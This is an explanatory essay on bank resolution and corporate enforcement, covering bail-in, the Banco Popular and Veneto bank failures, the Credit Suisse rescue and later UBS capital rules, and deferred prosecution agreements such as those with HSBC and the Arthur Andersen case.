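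A British bail-in also has direct effect only on shares and on debts governed by English law. For other debts, the Bank of England needs either a contract clause accepting bail-in or the cooperation of foreign authorities. It has made some progress with the United States, whose securities regulator has said it would not take enforcement action over a bail-in that follows an agreed design. But an agreement between regulators may not hold in a crisis, when each has its own depositors to protect.

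New capital alone doesn't stop a run. The bank in the table reopens with 82 of deposits and everyday debts, much of which customers and lenders could demand within days. If they withdrew 20, probably only a central bank could lend the bank that much cash so quickly. A loan against good assets is much safer for the public than a gift of capital, but taxpayers still carry some risk. In Britain, the Treasury must approve any resolution step that has implications for public funds.

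Finally, officials have little experience with bail-in. As of April 2026, the Bank of England had never used it, and cases were rare worldwide. Whoever first bails in a giant bank will rely on an untested estimate of H and take the blame if it proves too low. A merger or a guarantee can look safer during a crisis, and the Swiss authorities chose both for Credit Suisse in 2023 although they had prepared a bail-in. Investors seem to take the new rules seriously, since estimates of the implicit guarantee have shrunk in the United States, but they still consider a rescue likely.

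### Banco Popular and the Veneto banks

Within three weeks in June 2017, the European Union's new rules produced a success and an embarrassment.

Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, had suffered heavy withdrawals, and on 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank (ECB) declared it failing or likely to fail. The next day, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles the failure of large banks, sold it to its rival Santander for €1 (Single Resolution Board, 2017). Spain's resolution authority, FROB, carried out the decision, cancelling or converting all of Popular's shares and subordinated debt to cover estimated losses of up to €8.2 billion (FROB, 2017). Depositors had uninterrupted access to their money, and the authorities used no public funds.

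The case shows that officials will wipe out a big bank's owners and junior lenders when they can do so cheaply. But it was an easier test than a full bail-in, because Santander took on the business and its need for cash, so nobody had to reopen a weakened bank on its own. Senior bondholders also lost nothing. The sale made a large bank larger, and there may be no buyer for a bank of Santander's size, or when every bank is in trouble.

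On 23 June the ECB declared that two much smaller banks in north-eastern Italy, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, were failing. Each had about 1 percent of Italy's deposits. More than a third of their loans had gone bad, and they had lost 44 percent of their deposits in under two years. The Single Resolution Board (2017) declined to resolve them because neither provided critical functions and it expected their failure to cause no significant harm to financial stability. They would go through ordinary Italian insolvency instead.

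Two days later, the European Commission allowed Italy to spend about €4.8 billion in cash and offer up to €12 billion in guarantees, on the grounds that liquidation would seriously harm the regional economy, according to its *Commission approves aid for market exit of Banca Popolare di Vicenza* (2017). Intesa Sanpaolo, one of Italy's largest banks, took over the good assets. It had bid €1, on condition that the state cover the new business's capital needs, its restructuring costs and much of the legal risk, according to the Commission's *Orderly liquidation of Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca* (2017). The only other bidder wanted just 17 branches.

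Shareholders and subordinated lenders bore losses, but senior bondholders, who would have been next in line in a bail-in, did not. According to ANSA (2017), Prime Minister Paolo Gentiloni said the money was "certainly not for those responsible for the collapse" but for two million clients, small firms and the regional economy. The Green group in the European Parliament criticized the rescue in *Circumvention of EU Law sets a dangerous precedent* (2017). Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, denied that it circumvented EU law and said the rules left room for differences between banking systems. The Commission also expected the final cost to be much lower than the headline figures, because the state had a senior claim on the proceeds of the leftover assets.

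Vestager was probably right about the law, but the outcome still hurts credibility. One authority found that the failure would do too little harm to justify resolution, while another found that it would do enough to justify public money. Both findings can be true, since a bank failure can devastate a region without destabilizing the rest of Europe. But refusing a rescue doesn't deter anyone if somebody else can pay for one, as Italy could. Senior lenders to a mid-sized bank learned that they might do better if it was too small for resolution.

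### More capital or smaller banks

Critics of these rules would prefer not to rely on officials resolving a failing bank over a weekend. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue that banks should fund 20 to 30 percent of their assets with capital. A bank with 100 of assets and 25 of capital could lose 8 and open on Monday with 17 of capital, without officials having to make a difficult decision.

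The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) notes that capital is a relatively expensive source of funding, so higher requirements could reduce lending. The size of the extra cost is disputed. Suppose shareholders want a return of 10 percent and lenders want 4 percent. A bank with $5 of capital and $95 of debt pays $4.30 a year for its funding. With $15 of capital and $85 of debt, it would pay $4.90, and borrowers might pay 0.6 percentage points more. But its shares would be safer, and if shareholders accepted 6 percent as a result, the total would again be $4.30. The actual cost is presumably somewhere between these two figures. Some of the extra cost also comes from losing the implicit guarantee, which never saved society money. A more serious worry is that lending would move to firms outside the banking rules, which might then become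 too big to fail themselves.

Breaking up the largest banks would reduce the harm any one failure could do. The US Senate rejected a cap on their size by 61 votes to 33 in 2010. Smaller banks might lose some economies of scale, but a bigger problem is that small banks with the same weakness can fail together, and officials may then protect their creditors anyway, as they did in 2023. Higher capital helps in that case too, so it seems the better remedy.

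### The rules in 2026

American regulators are moving the other way. In March 2026 they proposed new capital rules based on Basel III, an international agreement, and a new formula for the surcharge. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the capital rules would raise the largest banks' requirements for the highest-quality capital by 1.4 percent and that the surcharge formula would cut them by 3.8 percent. The average surcharge would fall from 2.7 to 2.3 percent.

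Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the package. Together with easier stress tests and a looser limit on borrowing, it would reduce capital requirements for the very largest banks by 6 percent, or $60 billion, according to his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026). He objected in particular that the new formula gives short-term funding less weight because these banks rely on it more than regulators had expected. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that the changes remove overlaps and match requirements to actual risk, Banking Dive reported. The retreat is partial, since about $940 billion of required capital would remain by Barr's figures. The looser borrowing limit, final since December 2025, also lowered one of the minimums for loss-absorbing debt. The stress-test changes became final in September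 2026, and on 1 December Bowman told Congress that the capital and surcharge rules would follow shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

The FDIC wants to shorten wind-down plans as well. In June 2026 it proposed raising the filing threshold for insured banks from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which would exempt 16 of the 48 banks that now file, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. The remaining banks would submit less than half as much information, according to S&P Global. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, thinks the long narrative plans distract from the facts his staff would need in a real failure. He may be right, but the agency has also excused every bank from filing under this rule in October 2026 and in 2027, according to KPMG, so for a while it will receive neither the long plans nor the shorter ones.

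Britain has eased the rules mainly for smaller banks. Since January 2026, the indicative threshold for holding extra loss-absorbing debt has been £25 billion to £40 billion of assets, according to *Bank of England updates MREL requirements for financial firms*. A 2025 law lets the Bank of England recapitalise a failing small bank with money from the rest of the industry, which addresses the shortage of bonds to bail in. The Bank of England's *Maintaining a fit for purpose resolution regime* says the reforms draw on the Bank's experience resolving Silicon Valley Bank's British arm in March 2023.

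EU negotiators reached a similar deal in June 2025. It would bring more small and medium-sized banks into resolution and let deposit guarantee funds, which banks pay for, help cover the cost. A government in Italy's position would then have less reason to use its own money.

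## Credit Suisse in 2023

Credit Suisse was the first bank to fail, after the new rules came in, among those the Financial Stability Board lists as the world's most systemically important. It had a resolution plan and tens of billions of francs in bonds that officials could turn into shares. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities set the plan aside and arranged a sale, backed by state guarantees, to the bank's larger rival, UBS.

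### From the October withdrawals to the last weekend

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had been in trouble for years. In 2021 it lost about $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed, and it froze $10 billion of client funds invested through the finance company Greensill. In early October 2022 rumours spread on social media that the bank was about to fail. Customer deposits fell by 138 billion francs in the last three months of the year, more than a third of the total. (A Swiss franc was then worth slightly more than a dollar.) The bank raised 4 billion francs of new capital, much of it from Saudi National Bank, and the withdrawals slowed, but most of the money did not come back.

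The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 made investors nervous about banks everywhere. On 14 March Credit Suisse admitted to material weaknesses in its financial reporting. The next day the chairman of Saudi National Bank ruled out investing more, and Credit Suisse's share price fell by about a quarter. That evening the Swiss central bank and FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and that the central bank would lend to it if necessary. Credit Suisse then announced that it would borrow up to CHF 50 billion, but clients kept withdrawing more than CHF 10 billion a day.

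The Swiss government, which can issue emergency ordinances without waiting for parliament, issued one on 16 March and extended it on 19 March. The ordinance let the central bank lend Credit Suisse up to CHF 100 billion secured only by the right to be repaid before most other creditors in a bankruptcy, and up to another CHF 100 billion with a federal guarantee. It also let UBS and Credit Suisse merge without a shareholder vote and let FINMA order Credit Suisse to write off its AT1 bonds.

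UBS paid CHF 3 billion in its own shares, or CHF 0.76 for each Credit Suisse share, which had closed on Friday at CHF 1.86. The government promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on a group of hard-to-value assets after UBS had covered the first CHF 5 billion. Credit Suisse wrote its roughly CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds down to zero on FINMA's orders.

UBS had a strong bargaining position because it was the only buyer the authorities would accept, and they wanted a deal before Asian markets opened on Monday. The Financial Times reported that its first offer was about $1 billion. UBS later booked an accounting gain of roughly $29 billion on the purchase, more than half of which came from the AT1 write-off. It also took on a loss-making business and years of lawsuits, so the gain overstates how good the deal was for UBS.

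At the peak, Credit Suisse owed the central bank about CHF 168 billion. When UBS gave up the government's guarantees in August 2023, the government had paid nothing on them and had collected about CHF 200 million in fees. As with the American rescues of 2008, the profit is a poor measure of the risk. The guarantees came to CHF 109 billion, more than the federal government spends in a year.

### The plan that officials had prepared

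FINMA had prepared a bail-in of the whole group, and by that weekend the order was ready to sign. It would have cancelled the shares and the AT1 bonds and turned about CHF 57 billion of other bonds into new shares. The bank's main regulators in the United States and Britain had worked on the plan with FINMA for years.

| | Sale to UBS | Prepared bail-in |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | CHF 3 billion in UBS shares | Nothing |
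| AT1 bondholders (CHF 16 billion) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Holders of bail-in bonds (about CHF 57 billion) | Full repayment, from UBS | Shares in the recapitalised bank |
| Depositors | Full access to their money | Full access to their money |

The two options differ most for the holders of bail-in bonds, who lost nothing in the first real test of these bonds at a giant bank.

The bail-in would have roughly tripled Credit Suisse's core capital ratio. At the end of 2022 the bank had about CHF 35 billion of core capital, which is shareholders' money, against risk-weighted assets of CHF 250 billion, a ratio of 14 percent. Cancelling CHF 73 billion of bonds or converting them into shares would have raised the ratio to around 43 percent.

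Credit Suisse had enough capital on paper, but it was short of cash because its clients had stopped trusting it. Many were wealthy people who could move their money to another bank with a phone call, and after years of scandals and losses a higher capital ratio might not have changed their minds. Even if it had been recapitalised, the bank would have needed huge loans from the central bank on Monday morning. Switzerland had no permanent law allowing the government to guarantee such loans. The government had announced in March 2022 that it would introduce one, but parliament had not yet passed it.

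### Workable plan or dangerous experiment

In October 2023, the Financial Stability Board reviewed the year's bank failures and concluded that the bail-in had been a workable alternative. On this reading, officials lost their nerve, since they had already drafted the order and the bonds existed. The missing credit line is a poor excuse, because the government created one by emergency ordinance that weekend and could have used the same CHF 200 billion to support a bail-in.

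Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, argued that winding up the bank under the existing rules would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Several American banks were already struggling, and investors around the world held bail-in bonds issued by other large banks. If CHF 57 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds had turned into shares of uncertain value overnight, those investors might have sold their bonds in other banks, making it much more expensive for those banks to raise money. The conversion was also legally uncertain because many of the bondholders were American, and US securities law restricts who may receive new, unregistered shares. The Financial Stability Board's review listed this among the problems authorities still had to solve.

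In its December 2023 report, *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, FINMA said that it could have carried out the bail-in, but that the sale was more likely to restore confidence quickly and less likely to spread the crisis.

The plan's readiness is fairly well documented. The two readings disagree mainly about how markets would have reacted on Monday, which nobody knows. But officials could have had reason to avoid a bail-in even if they did not expect it to be a disaster. The enforcer's rule, that a penalty is worth carrying out if D + R is greater than H, assumes that the alternative is to do nothing, but in March 2023 the alternative was a milder penalty, the sale. Suppose the bail-in had benefits of 10 and collateral harm of 6, a net gain of 4. Suppose the sale, which also removed the bank's leaders and cost shareholders more than half of their remaining money, had benefits of only 5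 but collateral harm of 0.5, a net gain of 4.5. Officials would choose the sale, even though the bail-in passes the test.

The example leaves out how the sale affects the next crisis. If a larger UBS raises the expected harm of some later failure by 2, the bail-in was the better choice. Other officials would face that harm at an unknown date, so those deciding on a Sunday afternoon understandably gave it little weight.

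The parliamentary inquiry, which reported on 20 December 2024, credited the authorities with averting a global financial crisis that weekend and mainly blamed Credit Suisse's own directors and managers for the bank's collapse. It was much more critical of how the authorities had handled the preceding months. Ueli Maurer, the finance minister until the end of 2022, had told the rest of the government very little about the bank's condition that autumn, and the government had been slow to legislate for the guaranteed credit line. Ministers who learn of a crisis shortly before they have to decide are unlikely to try a procedure that nobody has used before.

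### Years of supervision without much effect

FINMA had been warning Credit Suisse for a long time. According to its 2023 report, it had completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals, issued nine reprimands and filed 16 criminal complaints. The enforcement proceedings covered money laundering controls, loans to Mozambique, the bank's spying on its own former executives and the Greensill funds. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA also carried out 108 on-site inspections and made 382 demands for changes as a result. It rated the risk as high or critical in 113 of those demands.

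These proceedings did little to deter the bank, partly because of the penalties available to FINMA. It could confiscate illegal profits, bar individuals from senior jobs and order a bank to reorganise, but it could not impose fines. It could also ruin the bank by withdrawing its licence, but nobody expected it to do that to an institution that handled so much of the country's lending and payments. FINMA could therefore credibly threaten little more than mild penalties.

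FINMA has asked for the power to fine, along with clearer rules on which manager is responsible for what. Fines alone would probably not have saved Credit Suisse. It paid large fines abroad and pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, and its shareholders bore the cost while the scandals continued. FINMA reported that the bank kept paying high bonuses in years when it lost money.

FINMA was lenient in one important respect. Credit Suisse's parent bank counted its foreign subsidiaries as assets and had valued them together, so gains on one could hide losses on another. When a change of method in 2017 required it to value each one separately, FINMA allowed a "regulatory filter" that kept most of the resulting losses out of the bank's capital calculations. The inquiry sharply criticised this concession and found that by 2022 the parent bank would have missed its capital requirements without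 it.

The filter made the bank look sounder than it was, and it probably made later enforcement harder. Once a supervisor has granted such relief, withdrawing it means announcing that a giant bank is short of capital, which might start a run. The delay also made it harder for the bank to shrink while it still had time, because selling a foreign business for less than its book value would have reduced the parent's capital.

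### The AT1 bonds in court

The write-off reversed the usual order of losses, since Credit Suisse's shareholders received CHF 3 billion and its AT1 bondholders received nothing. Regulators in the European Union and Britain quickly assured investors that they would impose losses on shareholders first. FINMA said that the contracts for Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds allowed a full write-off if the bank needed extraordinary government support.

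About 3,000 bondholders challenged FINMA's order, and on 14 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court cancelled it for two main reasons. First, the contracts allowed a write-off only if the bank's survival was in doubt as they defined it. The judges thought this condition did not hold, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state's loans had supplied cash rather than capital. Second, they thought the emergency ordinance could not authorise the write-off either, because it seriously interfered with property rights without a clear enough basis in law or the constitution.

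The first reason shows how reassuring the public can hinder enforcement. On 15 March, the authorities tried to stop the run by telling the public that Credit Suisse met its capital requirements. Four days later, they needed the bank to be in enough trouble to justify writing its AT1 bonds down to zero.

The court did not decide whether bondholders should get their money back. Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt*, thought it unclear whether the ruling would leave UBS liable for billions. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, and the case was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

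Other rulings have favored the authorities. In July 2026 a New York court rejected an appeal by bondholders who had sued Switzerland (Frank, *CS-Übernahme*, 2026). The Swiss Supreme Court has upheld the government's use of emergency powers in the rescue and dismissed a claim for damages against the state (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026).

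In October 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the finance ministry had acted lawfully when it cancelled or cut the outstanding bonuses of Credit Suisse's top three levels of management. The Federal Administrative Court, which later decided the AT1 case, had held that the ministry could only suspend the payments while the rescue lasted. The Supreme Court found this reading too narrow and said it ignored the legislature's intent. Bilanz welcomed the ruling as support for the government's crisis policy. The ruling is encouraging for FINMA, but only to a limited extent, because the bonus case concerned a banking law provision on pay at banks that receive state aid, while the AT1 case depends on the bond contracts and on an ordinance that the government extended the same day.

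The Supreme Court's decision will affect future threats whichever way it goes. If the write-off stands, investors will know that Swiss officials can wipe out AT1 holders while shareholders keep something, and they may demand more interest for that risk. If the court overturns it, officials in the next crisis will have to consider that a court may undo their decision years later, perhaps at great expense to the bank they saved. Officials could avoid much of this problem by writing clearer triggers into the law and the contracts, and by wiping out shareholders first.

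### A larger bank with no obvious buyer

In 2023 Switzerland could sell Credit Suisse to another Swiss bank, but it could not do the same if UBS failed. After the merger, UBS had assets of almost $1.7 trillion, nearly twice the country's annual output, while the next-largest Swiss banking group, Raiffeisen, had about CHF 300 billion. A foreign buyer would need the money, the approval of regulators in several countries, and a Swiss government willing to let it take over most of the country's banking for large companies.

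H has risen too. Many Swiss companies had accounts at both UBS and Credit Suisse and could shift their business if one got into trouble. They now depend more heavily on UBS for large loans and foreign trade, and smaller banks could not replace it quickly. A bail-in would also be larger. UBS has close to $200 billion of capital and loss-absorbing debt, and imposing losses on even part of that debt would alarm holders of other banks' bonds more than Credit Suisse's bail-in would have.

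Arguably, the merger made a bail-in more credible. Officials would no longer have a convenient sale as an alternative, and a bank of this size might be too expensive for Switzerland to rescue. The central bank can create unlimited francs, but much of UBS's business is in dollars, which the central bank would have to borrow from the Federal Reserve or take from its reserves. As in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a threat to stop paying is more credible when the funder has run out of money.

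That credibility is risky because it rests on a rescue being unaffordable rather than on a failure being tolerable. It also depends on nobody else paying for the rescue. UBS manages money for clients worldwide and has a large American business, so creditors could reasonably expect the Federal Reserve to lend Switzerland the dollars. On balance, a threat to let UBS's creditors take losses seems harder to carry out than the one officials abandoned with Credit Suisse in 2023.

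### The capital rules for UBS

The government's main response is to require more capital before the next crisis. It wants UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with core capital. At present UBS must cover about 45 percent of their value with core capital and can use AT1 bonds for another 17 percent, according to Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026).

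According to La Télé's *Bataille au Parlement sur les fonds propres d’UBS et la Lex UBS* (2026), the government argues that with full backing the bank could sell a subsidiary, such as its American one, in a crisis without reducing the parent's capital. If a subsidiary stands on the parent's books at 20 and sells for only 8 in a crisis, the parent loses 12. With 45 percent backing, the parent has 9 of core capital against the subsidiary, so the remaining 3 comes out of the capital that supports the rest of the group. With 90 percent it has 18, which more than covers the loss, and with 100 percent it could absorb the loss of the entire subsidiary.

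AT1 bonds worth 17 percent would add 3.4 in the first case, just enough to cover the gap, but only if officials could write them off in time. Keller-Sutter told parliament that relying on AT1 bonds was legally uncertain and might not work in practice. After the 2025 ruling, her objection seems right for the present bonds, although better contracts might resolve part of it.

UBS lobbied for a softer version that would require at least 50 percent core capital and allow AT1 bonds for the rest. The Council of States, parliament's smaller chamber, rejected that version on 23 September 2026. It also rejected the government's 100 percent requirement by 23 votes to 22, then chose 90 percent by 29 to 16 and let UBS decide how to cover the remaining 10 percent, according to La Télé's *Les États soutiennent la couverture à 90 % des fonds propres d’UBS* (2026). The chamber passed the whole bill by 33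 to 10.

UBS estimates that the change would cost it 3 billion francs a year, according to La Télé's *UBS recule légèrement après le vote du Conseil des États* (2026). EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026) reports UBS's estimate that the 90 percent version would add about $16 billion to the parent bank's core capital requirement. Some of the cost is a real burden on UBS and its borrowers, and some is only the loss of the implicit guarantee.

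According to La Télé's *Lex UBS : UBS dénonce un durcissement des fonds propres en Suisse* (2026), UBS also objects that the measure does not address the root causes of Credit Suisse's failure. UBS has a point, because clients left Credit Suisse over scandals, losses and rumours, and the group's official capital ratio was adequate on the day it was sold. But the parent bank's capital was weaker than it looked because of its foreign subsidiaries, which the new rule covers. FINMA and the central bank both support the full 100 percent.

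Like Kydland and Prescott's ban on building in a flood plain, the rule applies before a crisis, when officials can enforce it with little collateral harm. A bank that can sell its foreign businesses without damaging the parent is also easier to break up. But UBS would still be very large, and a run could still leave it short of cash.

On 24 November 2026 the economic committee of the National Council, the larger chamber, also backed 90 percent, preferring it to 80 percent by 13 votes to 12. It rejected the government's proposal of 100 percent by 17 to 7. The Swiss Bankers Association attacked the decision the same day and warned of consequences far beyond UBS, according to *Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council* (2026). The full National Council is due to take up the bill in its December session. If it agrees with the Council of States, parliament's work on the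 bill is finished. If it changes the text, the two chambers will probably not settle their differences until spring 2027, and opponents could then force a referendum.

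## Why prosecutors soften charges against large firms

A court can fine a convicted company and put it on probation, but the worst damage often comes from the reactions of regulators and clients. An accounting firm may lose the right to audit listed companies. A bank may have to defend its charter, the licence that lets it operate, and may lose permission to manage pension money. Clients sometimes leave before a trial begins.

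Prosecutors can ask for a fine of almost any size, but a regulator usually either revokes a licence or leaves it in place. Suppose a bank's crime deserves a penalty of $300 million, but losing its licence would cost the bank $20 billion and bring down some of its trading partners. If a conviction would lead to the loss of the licence, the prosecutor must choose between a far too harsh penalty and a deal that avoids a conviction. A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) lets the prosecutor collect the $300 million while the bank keeps its licence.

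### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. Andersen had destroyed documents related to Enron. The Justice Department negotiated with the firm over a guilty plea, and when talks failed, it charged Andersen with one count of obstructing justice (Brickey, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, 2003). A jury convicted the firm in June 2002 after a six-week trial.

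Andersen's fine was only $500,000, but the conviction ended its work for public companies, and about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs, according to *Indicting Corporations Revisited*.

Clients had started leaving months earlier. The Mises Institute published an estimate that compared companies audited by Andersen with similar companies audited by the other four large firms. From early February 2002, as news of the coming indictment spread, having Andersen as auditor seemed to cost a company about 6 percent of its market value. A company worth $10 billion could hope to recover $600 million by changing auditors. The estimate cannot separate the effect of fear of the indictment from the effect of what Enron's collapse had revealed about Andersen's work. Andersen might have failed even without a trial, because companies have little reason to hire an auditor that investors don't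 trust.

In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions allowed a conviction even if the firm's staff honestly believed they were acting lawfully. By then almost nothing was left of the firm, and although a government can refund a fine after a wrongful conviction, it could not bring back Andersen's clients and employees.

The Justice Department had already told prosecutors to consider such harm in 1999, when Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, issued a memo with eight factors to weigh before charging a company. One was disproportionate harm to shareholders and employees who had done nothing wrong. The factors were advisory until January 2003, seven months after the Andersen verdict, when Holder's successor, Larry Thompson, required prosecutors to consider them in every case. Thompson's memo also mentioned pretrial diversion,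 the practice from which DPAs developed, as a possible reward for cooperation.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* argues that defence lawyers made prosecutors reluctant to convict any company by repeating the story of Andersen's innocent employees. Andersen's collapse also reduced the number of big auditors from five to four, so KPMG's lawyers could argue soon afterwards that there were too few to lose another.

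### How a deferred prosecution agreement works

Prosecutors rarely have the staff to search a business with offices in dozens of countries, so they depend heavily on the company's own lawyers to interview employees, collect documents and report back. The two sides then negotiate a deal without a judge.

The company accepts a written statement of facts, agrees to pay a penalty and promises reforms. These reforms often include a new compliance programme, a compliance director and changes to the board, according to *Crime and Punishment*. The deal runs for a fixed period, commonly about three years. Accepting the facts is not a guilty plea, so the company gets no criminal record. But it usually agrees that prosecutors may use the statement against it if the case goes to trial.

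Prosecutors file the charges and the DPA in court together. Federal law normally requires a trial to begin within 70 days, so a judge has to approve the delay, but this gives judges very little power over the deal. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a judge may not reject a DPA for being too lenient. In the HSBC case, Judge John Gleeson approved the agreement but insisted on monitoring its progress. In 2017 another appeals court ruled that he had no authority to do so without signs of misconduct by the prosecutors. A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) normally avoids the courts. Werle proposes a law that would ban NPAs for companies and let judges check, before approving a DPA, that prosecutors had gathered enough evidence.

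Some agreements require a monitor, an outside expert whom the company pays and the prosecutors approve. The monitor tests the company's controls, interviews staff and reports to the prosecutors, usually in secret. In HSBC's case, Gleeson's demands made summaries of the reports public. Several years into the five-year agreement, the monitor found that compliance was still far from adequate and that some staff were resisting the reforms, according to *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016). The monitor also found "instances of potential financial crimes". Prosecutors nevertheless dropped the charges on schedule in December 2017.

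If a company breaks its deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can take the original charges to court, use the company's own admissions as evidence, and probably win. But prosecution would cause as much collateral harm as it would have when they offered the agreement, so they more often extend it or ask for more money.

UBS shows how mild the consequences of a breach can be. In 2015 prosecutors declared that the bank had broken a 2012 NPA over rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, by taking part in rigging currency markets. UBS agreed to plead guilty over LIBOR and pay $203 million. Garrett finds it puzzling that this was far less than the other banks agreed to pay for the currency offences. UBS had reported the currency rigging first, and US antitrust policy rewards the first firm to come forward, but that only partly explains why a bank that had broken an earlier deal was treated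 so leniently.

### The decision not to prosecute HSBC

Besides laundering drug money, HSBC moved about $660 million for customers in Iran, Cuba, Sudan, Libya and Burma in violation of US sanctions. Its staff removed identifying details from payment messages and added notes such as "do not mention Iran". From 2006 to 2009 its American bank gave Mexico the lowest risk rating for money laundering and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican subsidiary. In December 2012 HSBC admitted the facts and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. An analyst estimated that this was about five weeks of the bank's income, according to a Rolling Stone article quoted by the House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff.

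Their 2016 report draws on Treasury Department emails that show part of the internal debate. On 4 September 2012, the head of the Justice Department's money-laundering section told other agencies on a call that it was considering asking HSBC to plead guilty. The call included Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised HSBC at home. Six days later George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to Ben Bernanke at the Federal Reserve, with a copy to the Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner. He warned that prosecuting such an important bank could cause contagion, and suggested that the Americans were treating British banks unfairly.

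On 11 September the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told the other agencies that a guilty plea would force it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's US charter. It could not rule out a hearing. FSA officials replied that even the threat of revocation could cause a "global financial disaster". Senior Justice Department officials wanted to understand the consequences better before deciding, and asked the Treasury for guidance. The Treasury answered that it could not offer a meaningful assessment.

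On 7 November Holder, by then attorney general, attended a meeting with HSBC's executives, where the Justice Department offered the bank a deferred prosecution agreement covering both the money laundering and the sanctions violations.

The enforcer's estimate of H, the collateral harm, seems to have decided the case, but there is little sign that anyone calculated it. The Treasury told the committee in 2013 that it had found no economic analyses that prosecutors might have used. The most alarming forecasts came from British officials, who knew the bank well but also had reason to protect it. Much of the feared harm also depended on whether the Comptroller, an American regulator, would revoke HSBC's charter. If the Comptroller had been able to promise not to, a guilty plea would have looked much less dangerous.

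The staff report is limited because one party's staff wrote it, the committee never formally adopted it, and the Justice Department did not hand over its records. The emails came from Treasury officials who mostly learned of the prosecutors' thinking second-hand. They are good evidence that the money-laundering section recommended a guilty plea, and that the section's superiors studied the consequences and then offered something milder. But the claim that fear of a crisis was the deciding reason is an inference, though a reasonable one.

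Holder had presented the offer as "take-it-or-leave-it" and wanted the deal done by 14 November, but HSBC's lawyers were still sending heavily edited drafts in December. In the first version, an executive with a failing compliance score lost the entire year's bonus, while the final version covered only senior executives and said they "could" lose theirs. The final version also appears to shield HSBC and its employees from prosecution for previously disclosed transactions with people under sanctions for terrorism or weapons proliferation. HSBC still had to pay close to $2 billion, as first proposed, but it missed the deadline by almost four weeks without apparent penalty. Its lawyers may well have reasoned that Holder would not return to a prosecution he had just decided against.

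A state regulator had been bolder that summer. On 6 August New York's Department of Financial Services accused Standard Chartered, another British bank, of illegally processing at least $250 billion of transactions with Iran, and ordered it to appear nine days later. The press reported that Standard Chartered might lose its New York licence, and the bank settled the day before the hearing. The state's threat may have been more believable than a federal one because a state agency is less likely to be blamed for a global crisis. Federal officials then rushed the HSBC case to avoid what one Treasury official called being "beaten to the punch again", and prosecutors gave HSBC a penalty figure before the Treasury had finished counting the sanctions violations.

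### Holder's testimony and retraction

On 6 March 2013 Holder told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because a criminal charge could hurt the national or even the world economy. He added that their size was preventing settlements he considered more appropriate.

On 15 May he told a House committee that people had misconstrued this. "Banks are not too big to jail," he said, and promised that prosecutors would bring any case they could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. That promise is hard to reconcile with the treatment of HSBC, which had admitted the facts five months earlier. His March and May statements don't quite contradict each other, since in May he still acknowledged that a prosecution could hurt innocent people. But his March account fits the Treasury emails much better.

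In 2016 Holder again attributed the lack of cases against big banks after the financial crisis to insufficient evidence. The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016) treats the HSBC emails as a refutation. The emails show that prosecutors spared one bank despite strong evidence against it. But they are weak evidence about cases over the mortgage losses of 2008, where it could be much harder to prove that a banker had lied about a loan and not just misjudged it.

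### Whether convictions destroy companies

Fear of another Andersen rests on the belief that convictions often kill companies. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, examined the publicly traded companies convicted in federal courts between 2001 and 2010 and concluded that none had failed because of its conviction. An early draft listed 51 such companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Of these, 36 still operated under the same name and traded on the same stock exchange, 11 had merged or been sold on favourable terms, and four had failed for other reasons.

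None of the 51 companies failed, so the risk of a conviction destroying a firm like these cannot have been very high. If the risk had been 6 percent per conviction, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only about 4 percent. A 3 percent risk is harder to rule out, because a sample of this size would then show no failures about one time in five. Prosecutors might accept a 3 percent risk for an ordinary company, but for a bank whose collapse would do $500 billion of damage, it amounts to an average loss of $15 billion, more than any fine they could hope to collect.

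Selection is also a problem. Prosecutors were already offering DPAs to companies they thought a conviction might ruin, so the companies that survived conviction may have done so because prosecutors chose well. Andersen was a private partnership, so a study of public companies would not have included it. Garrett found only four bank convictions from 2001 to 2012, and only one, that of the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, involved a large international institution.

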